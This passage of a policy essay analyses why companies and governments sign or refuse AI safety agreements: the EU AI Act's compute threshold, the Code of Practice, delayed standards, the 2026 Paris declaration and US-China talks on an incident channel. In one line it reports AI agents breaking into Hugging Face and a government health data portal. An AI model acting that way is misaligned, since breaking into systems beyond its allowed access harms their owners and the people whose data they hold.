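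These powers make the deal easier to sign because each side can hope they will work in its favour. Suppose France thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Commission will raise the threshold if Mistral approaches it. In the earlier example, France would then oppose the duties only if it thought Mistral had a more than 60 per cent chance of growing that large. A member of Parliament who expects the Commission to lower the threshold to cover smaller, more efficient models can vote for the same text, even though one of them will be disappointed once the law is in force.

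The two companies' stakes soon became clear. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so Mistral had passed the Act's threshold before the Act took effect that August. A month later Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model was not enough to build a business on, and the company turned to helping customers use AI. The French and German governments had been in much the same position in 2023, but a year later France had a company facing the extra duties and Germany had much less reason to worry about them.

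### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office recruited independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand people took part. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared in July 2025, more than two months late.

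The list of risks that developers must assess shrank during drafting. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers need only consider. The final code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It also requires outside evaluators for a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

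| Company | Chapters signed | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three | The code supports transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | All three | The Act and the code could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Other parts would harm innovation, and the copyright chapter is overreach |
| Meta | None | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act |

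OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed all three chapters. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

Google may have signed the code despite disliking it because the alternative was worse. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. Suppose following the code costs a developer 4, proving compliance another way costs 6, and leaving the European market costs 50. The developer signs, even if it would much rather have no law at all. The EU could therefore get companies to accept fairly detailed commitments without first convincing them that the rules were good.

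Meta seems to have known its stake when it refused to sign. It had published the weights of its best models, and the law's exemptions for open-weight models don't apply to those with systemic risk. But Mistral also published weights, and it signed. Meta may have expected the Commission to soften the rules later, or it may have expected proving compliance in its own way to be less of a burden. Its public statement fits either explanation.

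The first list had 26 full signatories, many of them small companies with no model anywhere near 10²⁵ operations. These companies agreed to a safety chapter that might never apply to them, because it covers only models with systemic risk.

### Late standards and a later law

A company can show that its high-risk systems comply with the Act by following approved European technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write these standards by April 2025. Their joint committee missed the deadline, and the first draft reached public consultation only that October. The two bodies then shortened their approval process to finish more of the work in 2026, although some participants objected.

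In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the European Commission to postpone the AI Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, partly because the standards companies needed weren't ready. The duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that those standards were available, or by fixed dates at the latest.

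That plan would have rewarded delay, because each extra month the committee took would have postponed the duties by a month, up to the final date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which legislators passed in 2026, sets fixed dates instead. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

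With a fixed date, a late standard leaves a company less time to prepare and no longer delays its duties. But legislators have moved the date once, so a company may expect them to move it again. For example, a company might gain 1 unit from each month without a standard if legislators postpone again, and lose 0.5 units through rushed preparation if they don't. It would then expect to gain from delay if it put the chance of another postponement above one in three. The Commission can write the specifications itself if the committee is late, but this threat would be stronger if it had used that power instead of postponing the law.

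It's hard to say how much of the committee's delay was deliberate. The work was difficult and the first deadline was short. Companies that had not prepared gained from the postponement, but those that had already spent money on compliance lost part of their lead, so even the companies on the committee did not all stand to gain from delay.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, mostly by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

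The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives another official list, which adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out Sakana AI. But Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan had decided not to sign, according to elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The nine governments on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders joined the meeting, as named in Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, so the Dutch government may have mistakenly published a list of participants.

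Developers promise in the declaration to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut their models down, including during training. Many of the other promises are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing arrangements, and governments and companies will only explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026), and CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

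The wording also protects companies with known stakes. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, and a developer cannot shut down an open-weight model that other people run on their own computers. The declaration warns about people who strip the safeguards from such models, but also refers to preserving the benefits of publishing them. That probably made it easier for Mistral and Hugging Face to sign. It may also have helped Microsoft, which, according to the Mexican news outlet Expansión, has joined Meta and Nvidia in asking governments to avoid broad limits on open models.

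Most governments that signed can be fairly sure that their countries won't lead in AI. Few of them have a developer that could face costly tests, so they have little to lose from rules for frontier models and would gain better information about the risks. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a note quoted in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), warned that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them would have to choose between dependence and weakness. Governments that know their stake can find it easier to sign when others will bear most of the cost.

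The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the declaration. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so his government had heard the case for signing. Al Bayan doesn't list China among the participating governments, so China may not have refused to sign. The EU had no official representative at the meeting, although its rules are stricter than any in the declaration. Google had signed the EU's code and was helping to set up an American standards body, so it can't be opposed to every shared standard.

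### How many sign, and what they promise

Earlier statements attracted far more governments.

| Statement | Governments that signed | Main content | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study the risks together | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries | "Open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 countries | Human responsibility for AI weapons | No | No |
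| Paris, November 2026 | 6 countries | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, shared test results | No | No |

The figure for February 2025 comes from The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). None of the four statements is legally binding. From February 2025 onward, the statements' requests became more specific and fewer governments signed each one, which fits the idea that broad agreement often goes with weak obligations. The Bletchley Park statement fits less well because its requests were modest but it had fewer signatories than the next two.

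However, the number of signatures also depends on how many governments attended. More than 80 countries attended the military summit in A Coruña, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, so fewer than half signed. Ten governments, including France and the United States, took part in the Paris meeting of November 2026, and six signed. The more demanding Paris text was therefore signed by a larger share of attendees, perhaps because Macron had invited governments that were likely to agree.

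Vague wording can also lead a government to reject an agreement. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025 because the text lacked "practical clarity" and did not deal with national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The United States also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

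The United Nations has seen a similar split. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. When it voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted for them and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can't order anyone to do anything, so the United States had almost no compliance burden to fear. It objected to the UN's role itself. In September 2025 it had told the Security Council that it rejected any central control of AI by international bodies.

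Expansión reports that Donald Trump wants each country and company to manage AI's risks under its own rules. The leaders who raised the issue at the UN in September 2026 answered that models, data centres and cyberattacks cross borders. China has generally favoured the UN, where most members are developing countries that build no frontier models. It can expect more sympathy there for sharing technology than in a small group chosen by the United States.

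### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In late September 2026 Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington, and their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' statements, which describe the same plan under different names because the American government now calls AI "super intelligence". The next exchange would take place by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement gave no date for opening the channel and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to reveal.

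In mid-November the channel was still not working, and senior officials communicated mostly through direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account, in which Xi called for cooperation to reduce security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

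The two leaders discussed AI within the deadline, but the reports from Shenzhen describe a summit, not a working session of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange separately or whether both governments count the summit as that exchange.

An incident channel between the United States and China resembles Buchanan's example of liability for accidents, since neither government can be sure whose systems will cause the next incident. Suppose a warning benefits the country that receives it by 5 units and harms the country that gives it by 2, through embarrassment and lost secrets. If American systems cause a share s of the incidents, the United States expects a net gain of 5(1 − s) − 2s per incident and China expects 5s − 2(1 − s). Both expect to gain if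 s is between about 29 and 71 per cent.

The publicly known incidents of 2026 suggest that the share s may be high. Agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But American companies may disclose more incidents than Chinese ones, so the true share is hard to know.

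A channel for only the worst incidents would be easier to agree on. If a warning saves the receiver 20 and the sender still loses 2, both countries gain when s is anywhere between about 9 and 91 per cent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, added that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. Without those reports, a government might have nothing to pass on.

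Neither the US nor China has accepted limits on the AI race. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The day before, the State Department had announced a declaration with nine partner countries to protect AI supply chains and stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology. Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

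Each country's position serves its own interests. The United States is ahead and wants to stay ahead. China would gain from open access to chips and from rules that don't lock in the current order. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He thought September's modest results might be about the most the two governments could manage.

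### Why governments held back

A government might refuse a safety agreement because it knows the agreement would hurt it, because it doesn't know how it would be affected, or because it expects to lead and wants no limits on the leader. It could make the same public statement in all three cases.

The American record fits the last motive best. The United States declined the Paris declaration and, within a week, announced a supply chain agreement that protects its lead. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected to compare notes with China on how to test models before release. That is close to the first commitment in the Paris text, so the United States doesn't seem to object to cooperation on testing itself. It may prefer to cooperate where it can choose the partner and keep the results private. But Trump also dislikes international bodies and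 regulation in general, and he might have refused even if America were behind.

With military AI, each side may have been more certain of its own stake than of what the other would do. Officials at the A Coruña summit described a dilemma in which a country that limited itself could fall behind rivals with fewer constraints. A mutual promise between the United States and China partly removes that problem, since each is the rival the other worries about most. Neither country signed the principles in A Coruña, but according to Bessent, they made such a promise nine months later. They still need a way to check that it is being kept, and neither army would want to show the other how its weapons make decisions.

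Japan is the clearest case of a government that says it doesn't know enough yet. Kihara said it was too early to prejudge any particular approach, and the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, promised to cooperate on risk assessment and information sharing. Helm's work on acid rain gives a reason to be cautious about accepting this explanation, since a government with a settled objection can say the same thing. Japan may also have wanted to keep the subject open for its own meeting, as Takaichi said the country would host an international AI summit as soon as possible. Britain plans to put AI near the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

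These later meetings could help distinguish between Japan's possible motives. If Japan was waiting for better evidence, it should become more willing to accept specific tests as that evidence arrives. If it only wanted a larger part in writing the text, it may sign much the same promises at its own summit, whether or not anyone has learned more.
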